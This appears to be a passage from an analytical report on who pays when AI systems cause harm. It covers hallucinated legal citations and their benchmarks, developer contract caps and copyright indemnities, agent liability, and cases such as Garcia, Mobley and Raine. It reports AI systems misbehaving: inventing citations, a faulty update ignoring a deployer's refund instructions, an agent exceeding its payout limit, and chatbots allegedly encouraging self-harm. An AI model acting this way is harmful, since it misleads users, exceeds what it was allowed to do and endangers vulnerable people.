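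The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). This duty would give lawyers a stronger reason to check citations, but it wouldn't shift any liability to the developer or change the developer's incentives.

Improving the experts' ability to check can make the AI less accurate (Proposition 3). This can happen when the developer is liable but lawyers value their reputations enough to check anyway. The developer can either make the AI so reliable that lawyers stop checking, or spend less and rely on them to catch its errors. When lawyers get better at catching errors, the developer pays less in damages under the cheaper option. It may then switch to that option even if the more reliable AI would have been better for the two sides combined. With the numbers above, a unit of reliability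 saves the developer 1.5 if lawyers catch half of all hallucinations, but only 0.3 if they catch 90%.

As in the earlier two-firm model, raising the lawyer's share of the damages leads the lawyer to check more and the developer to invest less.

### When user liability is enough

But if buyers can see how accurate the AI is, a lawyer who must pay for errors will pay more for a model that makes fewer of them, so the developer can profit from improving it. In the example with a 50% baseline, the developer would raise reliability to 64%, the lawyer would still check, and the two would earn 1.33 together, more than under any rule in the table. De Chiara and colleagues connect this to an older result by Hay and Spier. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) shows that making users pay for the harm they cause to third parties gives both sides the right incentives,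 as long as users can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety and can afford the damages.

When users cannot pay for all the harm they cause, Hay and Spier find that making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may help. If a user causes harm of 20 and has only 5, the manufacturer would owe 15. People who represent themselves in court are close to this situation. They make up more than half of the American cases in Charlotin's database, and they often lack access to the paid databases that lawyers use to check citations. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges have not imposed big fines on them. That seems fair, but it leaves both the user and the developer with little financial reason to prevent the error.

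*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) suggests that developers build citation checks into free chatbots, or have the chatbots decline legal work they can't do reliably. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 with search tools caught every non-existent citation. But it took about 15 steps per excerpt, which the developer would have to pay for on a service that earns no subscription revenue.

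### Is accuracy still hidden?

Independent testers now publish error rates, which weakens the assumption behind Remark 3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, on factual questions that it cannot answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the firm found rates between 4% and 59% among leading models.

These figures differ from the share of answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much a model knows. A model that knows 95 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives 3 wrong answers, while one that knows 50 and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives 5. A lawyer needs to know both how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know, preferably on legal questions.

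*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited from memory existed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of their citations, while some small models invented around 20%. A model with extra legal training invented 11.1%, so a buyer can't assume that a specialized legal model is safer than a good general one.

The low rates also count against a literal reading of Remark 3, since leading developers have reduced invented citations without paying for the sanctions. They may want to keep customers who notice errors, or accuracy may have improved with general progress, which the formal model treats as a higher baseline. Progress has been uneven in free products, whose users cannot offer a higher price for a more careful model. Liu and colleagues asked eight default models from the free version of ChatGPT to draft American legal documents.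 The rate of fake citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for one from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

Published hallucination rates also depend on the database used to check the citations, since a real case missing from the database looks fabricated. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the database, and the reported hallucination rate changed.

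### Do buyers use the figures?

Little direct evidence shows whether lawyers choose products by their error rates. Hicks cites an industry report in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work, but they may choose it for its price or convenience, or because it is accurate enough. Vendors evidently expect buyers to care about errors. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin has tracked how legal technology companies advertise their handling of hallucinations, and found that most overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

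Buyers of specialised legal tools have few figures to judge them by. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. They did better than the general-purpose GPT-4, but some providers had promised "hallucination-free" citations. The study predates both companies' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé, as the legal research site LLRX points out.

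*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) reports a more recent test, which used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 American states. Westlaw's survey tool got 42% wrong, Lexis+ AI got 36% wrong, and a research system that some of the same team had helped to build got 17% wrong. Answering "yes" every time would have got 50% wrong.

The commercial tools may be somewhat better than these results suggest. The answer key came from government lawyers, who had missed some laws. Correcting those omissions cut the research system's error rate to 8%, but the researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial products. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw's tool to fit its 300-character limit. The errors counted here are wrong answers about what a state's law contains, so the rates don't measure how often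 the tools invent cases.

A law firm could not use these results to work out how much more a safer tool is worth for, say, contract disputes in Ohio. The firm could run its own trial on questions it has already researched, which would take time but would at least test the tool on the kind of work the firm does. A person without a lawyer can't run such a trial.

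## AI supply contracts and copyright indemnities

AI companies sell access to their models on standard terms that leave most losses with the customer, in this case the deployer. For example, if a law firm tests a chatbot carefully but still cites a case the chatbot invented, the contract will usually prevent the firm from recovering its losses from the supplier. The main exception is copyright. Several large suppliers offer business customers an indemnity, which is a contractual promise to cover their losses, for copyright claims over a model's output. Some of these suppliers pay only if the customer has kept certain safeguards switched on, which gives the customer a reason to do part of the safety work.

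### What the standard terms do with risk

Developers promise very little about quality. Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service provide its Claude models and their output "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Customers must decide whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it, and must warn their own users to check factual statements. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 went slightly further by promising that the service would broadly match its documentation, but made customers "solely responsible" for how they used the output. A travel agency whose chatbot invents a refund policy would struggle to show that the developer had broken a promise.

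If the agency could show that, a liability cap would limit what it could recover. Anthropic limits each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". It also excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and applies both limits even to negligence, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement set the same cap. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect in January 2026, and its automated summary gives the same limit. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for trial versions at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower.

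Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model. Google Cloud bars customers from using its generative AI "for clinical purposes" or in products aimed at under-18s, and it can suspend a customer immediately if it suspects a breach of the age rule. Anthropic can also suspend customers who it reasonably believes have broken its rules, and it accepts no liability for any resulting losses. A developer can suspend a customer without going to court, and the threat is effective even against a start-up that could not pay damages. Banks that process card payments have similar power over shops.

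To use that power, a developer has to know what its customers are doing. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep customers' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it previously agreed to store less of their data. Customers learn less about the developer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers request an independent audit report once a year, but the report covered security controls, not how often the model gave wrong answers.

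Under the indemnities in these contracts, the developer defends the customer against some intellectual property claims, and the customer defends the developer against claims that arise from the customer's own conduct. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer's indemnity covered any claim related to an application the customer had built. If the hotel from the earlier example sued OpenAI because the agency's chatbot had invented a cancellation policy, the agency would have had to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The liability cap did not apply to indemnities, so there was no limit on what the agency could owe. Anthropic's customer indemnity is narrower and covers claims about the customer's inputs or about uses that break Anthropic's rules. The hotel could still sue under either arrangement because it never signed the contract.

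### A $24,000 cap and a $600,000 loss

Suppose the travel agency pays a developer $2,000 a month. A faulty update makes the model ignore the agency's instructions, and over a busy weekend the chatbot promises refunds that the agency does not owe. The agency pays $350,000 to honor them and loses another $250,000 in profit when it takes the chatbot offline.

The agency first has to prove that the developer broke the contract or was negligent. If it succeeds, the exclusion of lost profits removes the $250,000. An arbitrator might treat the refunds as a direct loss, but the cap then reduces the remaining $350,000 to $24,000, which is 4% of what the agency lost. If the agency had signed up only a month before the loss, it would have paid $2,000 in fees and could recover no more than that. The cap also falls whenever the developer cuts its prices, although the possible loss stays the same.

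The cap affects how much the developer will spend on testing updates. Suppose better testing would cut the yearly chance of this failure by one percentage point. That would reduce the agency's expected losses by $6,000 a year, but the developer's expected damages by only $240. Across 1,000 similar customers, the testing would prevent $6 million in expected losses a year and save the developer $240,000. The developer would spend $1 million on this testing only if it expected to lose enough customers without it.

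### Are caps reasonable?

The usual defence of liability caps is that the developer charges everyone roughly the same price without knowing what they will do with the model. A developer might have 99 customers with recipe apps, each with an expected loss of $100 a year, and one with a medical triage service and an expected loss of $1 million a year. If it accepted unlimited liability and couldn't tell them apart, it would have to add about $10,100 to each customer's annual bill, and the recipe companies would leave. With a cap, the triage company bears its own risk, and it knows far more than the developer about its patients and about whether a nurse checks the answers.

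This is a good argument for losses that depend on how the customer uses the model, but it is much weaker for the faulty update, which the agency could neither foresee nor prevent. The developer can reasonably reply that a bad update hits every customer at once. If 1,000 customers each claimed $600,000, the claims would total $600 million, and the developer could not pay more than it has.

Contracts can also cap liability somewhere between a year's fees and no limit. If the developer in the example owed up to five years' fees, or $120,000 per customer, better testing would save it $1.2 million in expected damages, more than the testing's $1 million cost. The limit can also vary by kind of failure. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct but kept it for ordinary carelessness.

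Competition might produce better terms if customers could shop around, but the terms offered to consumers differ little. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French developer Mistral, using 21 documents archived in November 2025. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service's terms, then resolved their disagreements with an adjudicator. All six companies refused to give assurances about quality, even to paying users. They also made users liable for the output and accepted no liability for it themselves.

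The researchers point out that users cannot inspect the model or change the filters, so they carry responsibility for something they barely control. The researchers argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, though courts would have to decide. They also found that Mistral's terms forbid customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it. Such a clause could keep other deployers from learning about a fault.

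Terms for programmers vary more. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The companies consistently gave users rights in the code and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful, but they differed over who pays for lawsuits. Replit and Cursor require users to cover certain claims against the company, while OpenAI indemnifies some business customers. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid. The sample is small, and some of the variation arises because it mixes consumer and business contracts.

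Among AI vendors generally, 88% capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, according to March 2025 figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford. Only 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. These percentages count each vendor equally, whatever its size. Because the largest suppliers do offer copyright indemnities, the share of business customers who could get one may be well above a third.

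### Microsoft's copyright commitment

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure platform. If a copyright holder sues a business customer over a model's output, Microsoft promises to defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer has used the required guardrails and filters. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what Azure customers have to do, depending on what their product is for:

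| Product | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| All products | A standing instruction that tells the model not to infringe copyright |
| All products | Tests for copied material, a fix for any significant continuing problem, and a report of the results |
| Open-ended writing | A filter that blocks known protected text, and one that blocks attempts to get round the model's rules |
| Open-ended coding | A detector that blocks known code or labels it with its licence, which the customer must then follow, and the same filter against rule-breaking |
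| Images, speech transcription and other uses | Nothing further |

Most of these requirements took effect on 1 December 2023. Microsoft can add requirements, but customers get six months to comply with new ones for existing products. To have Microsoft take over a claim, a customer must hand over its test report and show that it met every requirement. Microsoft asks for none of this from companies that use its Copilot assistants with fixed safety systems, because they have no settings to misconfigure.

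Customers can also choose to run a filter in the background, which makes the product feel faster because users see a reply before the check is finished. Since May 2024, Microsoft's indemnity has not covered text that the filter flags after the user has received it, so customers who choose this option take on more risk. The indemnity still covers flagged code if the customer followed the licence.

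### How the conditions change each side's incentives

Suppose a customer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $1 million copyright claim, for an expected loss of $20,000. A filter would halve that chance but cost the customer $5,000 a year, mostly because it sometimes blocks harmless replies.

| Microsoft's promise | What the filter saves the customer | Does the customer use it? | Expected loss left with Microsoft |
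|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | Yes | $0 |
| Pays every claim | $0 | No | $20,000 |
| Pays only if the filter is on | $20,000 | Yes | $10,000 |

Without an indemnity, the customer uses the filter, but Microsoft loses nothing directly if the filter is poor. If Microsoft paid every claim, it would have a reason to improve the filter, but the customer would have no reason to switch it on. Making the indemnity conditional on using the filter gives both a reason to act. This works like the negligence standard in the earlier two-firm model, except that the supplier pays for the remaining harm.

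The indemnity also deals with hidden effort on both sides. The customer cannot judge how good Microsoft's filter is, but it doesn't need to, because Microsoft pays when the filter fails. The offer to pay is believable evidence of the filter's quality, just as a landlord's offer of free heating is believable evidence of good insulation. Microsoft only needs to check whether the customer followed the list of requirements, not how carefully it works in general. A filter setting is easy to record, but the test report leaves more room for argument because Microsoft does not define how much copying is "significant".

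The indemnity can also lead customers to spend too much on precautions. In the last row of the table, keeping the indemnity is worth $20,000 to the customer, but the filter prevents only $10,000 of expected harm, so the customer would accept a filter that cost it $15,000. Microsoft writes the list of required precautions and saves money whenever customers take more care, so it may ask for too much. Customers who find the list too burdensome can choose another supplier, but only if they read it before they build their product.

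Microsoft's copyright indemnity has less effect on model training, because OpenAI trains the models. A model that copies less would save Microsoft money, but OpenAI would gain only if Microsoft passed some of the cost of claims back to it or threatened to buy from another supplier.

### Looser conditions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also exclude copyright indemnity if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. This condition is shorter than Microsoft's list but much less certain. A customer has to work out which features are relevant, and it can lose its protection because of something one of its users did.

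| Supplier | Safeguards the customer must use | Some other claims it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Those on a published list | Text that a background filter flags too late |
| OpenAI | Any relevant feature that OpenAI provides | Output that someone has changed or combined with other products |
| Google Cloud | Citations, filters, instructions and other tools that Google provides | Output that the customer has changed, or used after a complaint |
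| Anthropic | None listed, but use must follow its terms | Claims that arise from the customer's changes, inputs or other technology |

OpenAI's indemnity excludes output combined with products OpenAI did not supply. An agency that puts a model's answers on its own website is arguably doing this. Read literally, the clause would remove the indemnity from many of the companies that most need it. Anthropic's similar exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

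Google Cloud has one indemnity for copyright claims that Google broke the law by training a model on someone's work, and another for copyright claims about a particular output. Only the output indemnity excludes customers who disable filters, which makes sense because customers can affect what the model produces but have no influence over its training data. The output indemnity also applies only to paid services on Google Cloud's published list, which includes its Gemini models.

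### Why copyright but not bad advice?

These indemnities have no cap. Under its terms, Anthropic could pay a $5 million copyright judgment in full for a customer that spends $24,000 a year, but would owe that customer at most $24,000 if the model's bad advice ruined its business. The suppliers don't offer the same indemnity for injuries or discrimination either. They don't give their reasons in the contracts, but we can guess at some from the details of the exclusions.

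Suppliers offer copyright indemnities partly out of habit. Microsoft notes that it has defended customers against intellectual property claims for decades, so lawyers on both sides already knew how such a promise worked. Suppliers have to fight the big copyright cases anyway, since a ruling that training is unlawful would threaten their whole business. Defending a customer in a similar case costs relatively little extra and lets the supplier control the arguments. Anthropic's terms, for example, give the indemnifying party control of the defence, though the customer can refuse a settlement that makes it admit wrongdoing.

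What suppliers cover also seems to depend on who controls the risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refuse to cover trademark claims that arise from using output in trade, which depend on what the customer does with a name or logo. Whether a model repeats a newspaper article depends much more on the model. Injuries and bad advice are more like the trademark claims. The same wrong answer about a drug might be harmless in a quiz app and fatal in a clinic, and the supplier can't see which it will be. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare but tells customers to verify its answers and not to rely primarily on them when making decisions about patients.

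Suppliers' control over training does not fully explain why they cover copyright claims more readily than other claims, because a model's bias against some job applicants may also come from its training. Copying is also easier to detect. Software can compare a reply with known articles or code and block a match, so a supplier can ask the customer to run that software and promise to pay if it fails. No filter can reliably recognise bad medical advice, or a hiring recommendation that looks fair but is part of a discriminatory pattern. To cover those harms, the supplier would have to insure against the customer's general carelessness, which it cannot observe.

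If this is right, suppliers cover the harms that are easy to check for, which may not be the ones they could do most to prevent. Similar promises might also be possible for other such harms. For example, a supplier could cover losses from a refund that its software should have blocked, if the customer had switched the software on. It could not sensibly cover every bad answer this way.

### Measuring the effect

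Microsoft's conditions don't show how many claims it has paid or refused, or how many customers switched on a filter because of the indemnity. Public court records would be an incomplete guide, because Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private. A lack of reported disputes therefore would not show that customers and suppliers agreed about the conditions.

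Microsoft could measure part of the indemnity's effect from its own records. From December 2023, customers had to use extra filters with writing products to keep their cover, but not with image products. If use of the filter against rule-breaking rose much more after that date among customers with writing products than among those with image products, the indemnity would be a likely cause. Petrol stations exempt from the chip card rule provided a similar comparison. Microsoft's comparison would show only whether customers used the filters. Finding out whether the filters prevented copying would require testing the products before and after the filters were switched on.

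A customer who installs the filter against rule-breaking to keep the indemnity may also make the chatbot harder to misuse in ways unrelated to copyright. The filter checks for attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, and people make such attempts for many purposes besides copying a book. The test for protected text has no such side benefit, because an entirely original reply can still be dangerous.

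### When the model acts for the customer

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as sending emails or making purchases, as well as answering questions. Suppliers have recently added terms that make the customer responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's terms for its agents, which it calls dots, include the sentence "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The user must also set limits, supervise the agent and promptly raise any payment errors with the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas dates this clause to 30 September 2026.

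Google Cloud defines agents as systems that act "on behalf of Customer in a supervised or autonomous manner", so even an unsupervised agent acts for the customer. According to ConductAtlas's automated summary, Google's terms dated 12 October 2026 extended its usage restrictions to agents and now require customers to indemnify Google for breaches involving agents. Treude had already found the same approach in the terms for coding tools, which treated an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however autonomously the agent had acted.

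Making the customer pay encourages some useful precautions. If the travel agency lets an agent issue refunds, it can in a few minutes limit each refund to $100. Closer supervision costs much more. Checking 500 refunds a day at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours of work, which would cancel much of the saving from using an agent. OpenAI asks only for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", so the agency could review a sample. It would then pay for the errors it missed, including those a more reliable agent would not have made.

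A conditional indemnity could cover some of these errors. Suppose the agency sets its $100 limit and the agent pays out $2,000. Both the limit and the payment would be in the logs, so neither side would have to prove how careful the other had been. The developer could agree to cover the extra $1,900. That would give the developer a reason to make agents stay within limits and the agency a reason to set them. The copyright indemnities would not cover this loss because it involves no copyright claim. The developer would also need to exclude cases where the agency's instructions conflicted, such as a $100 limit alongside an order to refund every cancelled flight in full.

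## Lawsuits and product liability against upstream suppliers

A developer and a deployer can agree on who will pay for a harm, but their contract doesn't bind the injured person. Someone put in hospital by a chatbot's bad advice can sue both firms despite any liability cap in that contract. The injured person must still persuade a court that the developer, which they may never have dealt with, owes them anything. American judges have begun to consider this question in a handful of cases, and the European Union has answered part of it in a new law on defective products.

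### Google and the Character.AI chatbots

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. He became attached to one of the characters and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

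In Garcia's account, as set out by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the app's founders developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies. In 2023 Google supplied the new company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders. The judge had to take this account as true at that stage of the case.

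Character Technologies both developed and deployed its model, so Garcia did not need to sue an upstream supplier to reach a company that could have changed the model's training or checked users' ages. Her case tests upstream responsibility only through the claims against Google, which was not selling access to a finished model as developers usually do.

Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. Under Florida law, a component manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its component. If the component is not defective, the manufacturer is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, and that design made the product dangerous. Google replied that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google components and that Google had not helped integrate any.

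In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google to continue. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property to the app's design, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's response that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

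A developer that rents its model to a companion app could hardly deny supplying a component, but it would probably argue that the component was not defective. A model that can play any character convincingly is useful to a novelist but may be dangerous for a lonely child, and the deployer chooses the audience. If a court agreed, the injured person would have to show that the developer participated substantially in designing the app. This could discourage developers from helping their customers, since a developer that never discusses a customer's product has taken no part in its design. American courts generally don't count technical advice alone as substantial participation, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

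The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies to cause harm. For this claim, she must show that Google actually knew, not just that it should have known. She cited evidence that Google employees had researched the dangers of its chatbots and reported them internally. If judges accept this kind of evidence, a developer that studies its model's dangers takes on a legal risk that a developer doing less research avoids.

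Character Technologies and Google also argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that its output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The defendants said they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore no duty to protect him. The judge found that they could owe a duty anyway, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

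That reasoning about control fits Character Technologies better than Google, because Character Technologies could add an age check to its app, while Google could at most have required one in its cloud contract. A trial might have separated the two companies' roles, but in January 2026 Garcia and all the defendants agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The case therefore ended without a finding that Google had supplied a component, and no appeals court reviewed the theory.

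### Workday and its customers' hiring decisions

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, and he alleges that the software discriminates on all three grounds. He sued Workday, although it was not the employer for any of the jobs.

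*Mobley v. Workday* is relevant here even if the software contains no foundation model, because Workday supplies a tool, an employer uses it to make decisions, and the rejected applicant has no contract with Workday. The American discrimination laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday said it was neither, because it only sold software.

In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Mobley, a rejected job applicant, had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. But the anti-discrimination laws he sued under define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Workday could be liable as an agent if its customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. Mobley had received a rejection in the middle of the night,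 which suggested that nobody at the employer had read his application.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would be liable in that case unless the law also covered the vendor.

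The gap is narrower for unintentional discrimination. An employer can be liable for disparate impact, which means using a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if it meant no harm. Employers therefore already have a reason to want fair software, but they lack a good way to check it, since each sees only its own applicants and not how the vendor trained the tool. Few employers would spend $1 million on a test, but if the vendor ran it and 2,000 employers used the feature, it would cost $500 per employer. This is a good argument for giving the vendor some of the liability, but not all of it, because an employer still decides which features to switch on and whether a person reviews the rejections.

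In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over, which people have to choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had only a "low bar" to clear. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Workday can ask the court to reconsider once the two sides have exchanged evidence. Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. It lost that argument, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 Lin refused to let it appeal immediately.

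More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve it and to reject proposed classes that could cover millions of applicants. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday maintains that it only sells software and made none of the disputed decisions. Workday says each customer enables and configures the disputed features, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. If so, whether Workday acted as an agent would depend on the particular job.

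Workday disputes causation, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. The records produced contain no age data, and the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the applicants have a serious problem, because they can't calculate disparate impact between groups without knowing who was in each group.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This shows very little, because a useful comparison would also include successful applicants. Suppose employers without the feature reject 80 out of 100 older applicants, and employers with it reject 95. If only unsuccessful applicants join the lawsuit, they will all report the same outcomes, whichever kind of employer they applied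 to.

Workday has tested its software for bias, but in June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, according to Law360. Courts are less able to obtain a supplier's test results if the supplier does its testing through its lawyers. The ruling may encourage more testing, since companies need not fear that the results will be used against them, but it also makes the results less useful to employers choosing software.

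### OpenAI in both roles

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, so if the parents prove in *Raine v. OpenAI* that it spent too little on safety, split incentives between a developer and a deployer can't be the reason.

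OpenAI may also have had too little incentive to prevent the harm, because the loss fell on the Raine family and OpenAI bears it only if a court orders it to pay or customers leave. A parent choosing a chatbot can't easily see how it will behave late in a long conversation with a teenager in distress. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI had acted on a harm for which large companies were already suing it, and had done less about one that had brought few lawsuits until then.

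OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The first point is about causation, and a jury would need expert evidence to weigh it. The other two are about control, and imply that OpenAI had done its part and Adam had got round its safeguards. But a company that expects teenagers to use its product can also expect some of them to ignore the terms, so the argument depends on how easy the safeguards were to avoid.

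The causal chain is longer still when the victim is a stranger. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A deployer in OpenAI's position would make the same argument, and the developer that supplied the model would add that it had never seen the conversation.

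In January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT, including *Raine*, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, so the cases may raise some of the same questions about Microsoft that the Garcia settlement left open about Google. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) says the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

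### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces 1985 rules that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, however the customer receives it, and counts a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. Manufacturers are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if no one proves they were careless.

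Component makers face this liability too. If a defective component makes a product defective, and the product's manufacturer included it or agreed to its inclusion, the injured person can claim from either company. A component can be intangible, or a digital service that the product needs to work, which seems to describe a model that an app uses over the internet. No court has yet ruled on that, but the injured person starts in a much better position than Garcia did against Google.

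Suppose a start-up sells an app that reads medicine labels aloud to people with poor sight. The app sends a photo of each label to a developer's model, which returns the text. The model misses a decimal point and returns 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg, so a user called Anna takes ten times her proper dose. Her injuries cost her €60,000. The developer could have trained the model on more labels, and the start-up could have checked each dose against a list of normal doses.

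Anna can sue the start-up, the developer or both. She has to prove that she suffered harm, that the app or the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The photo and the model's answer are on the companies' servers, where she can't see them. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose what they have. If a company refuses, the court will presume that its product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as Anna shows it is likely. The companies can then try to prove otherwise.

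She doesn't have to prove that either company was careless, but she may face a similar argument about what "defective" means. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. An app that misreads one label in ten is surely defective, but that is harder to say of one that misreads one in ten million, particularly if pharmacists err more often.

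The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the start-up's app. For example, the start-up might have shrunk every photo to save money, so that decimal points disappeared before the model received them. Manufacturers in most member states can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument would be difficult here, because developers have known for years that models misread images.

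### Who pays in the end

If both the app and the model were defective, each company owes Anna the full €60,000, though she can collect it only once. Neither a clause in the app's terms denying liability to her nor a cap in the contract between the developer and the start-up reduces what they owe her.

Whichever company pays Anna can then claim a contribution from the other under national law. If the start-up has paid and a court considers the developer 70% responsible, the start-up can claim €42,000 from the developer. Their contract matters again here, because the Directive protects Anna and not the start-up. The Directive expressly allows small software suppliers to agree with their customers that the customers won't seek such contributions from them. It has no such provision for large developers, so whether they can do the same will probably depend on national contract law.

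Now suppose this accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, and the developer could halve that chance for €2,000. The work would prevent €3,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. The developer's decision depends on how much of the €60,000 it expects to bear:

| Contract between the companies | Start-up bears | Developer bears | Developer saves by halving the risk | Does it do the work? |
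|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | €18,000 | €42,000 | €2,100 | Yes |
| Developer's liability capped at €24,000 | €36,000 | €24,000 | €1,200 | No |
| Start-up must cover all claims about its app | €60,000 | €0 | €0 | No |
| Same promise, but the start-up has only €10,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 | €2,500 | Yes |

The table's figures depend on the contract terms being valid and, for the cap, on Anna collecting from the start-up. If she collected from the developer instead, the developer would pay her €60,000, recover €18,000 and bear €42,000 despite the cap. A developer can't be sure how much a cap will save it, because the claimant chooses whom to sue.

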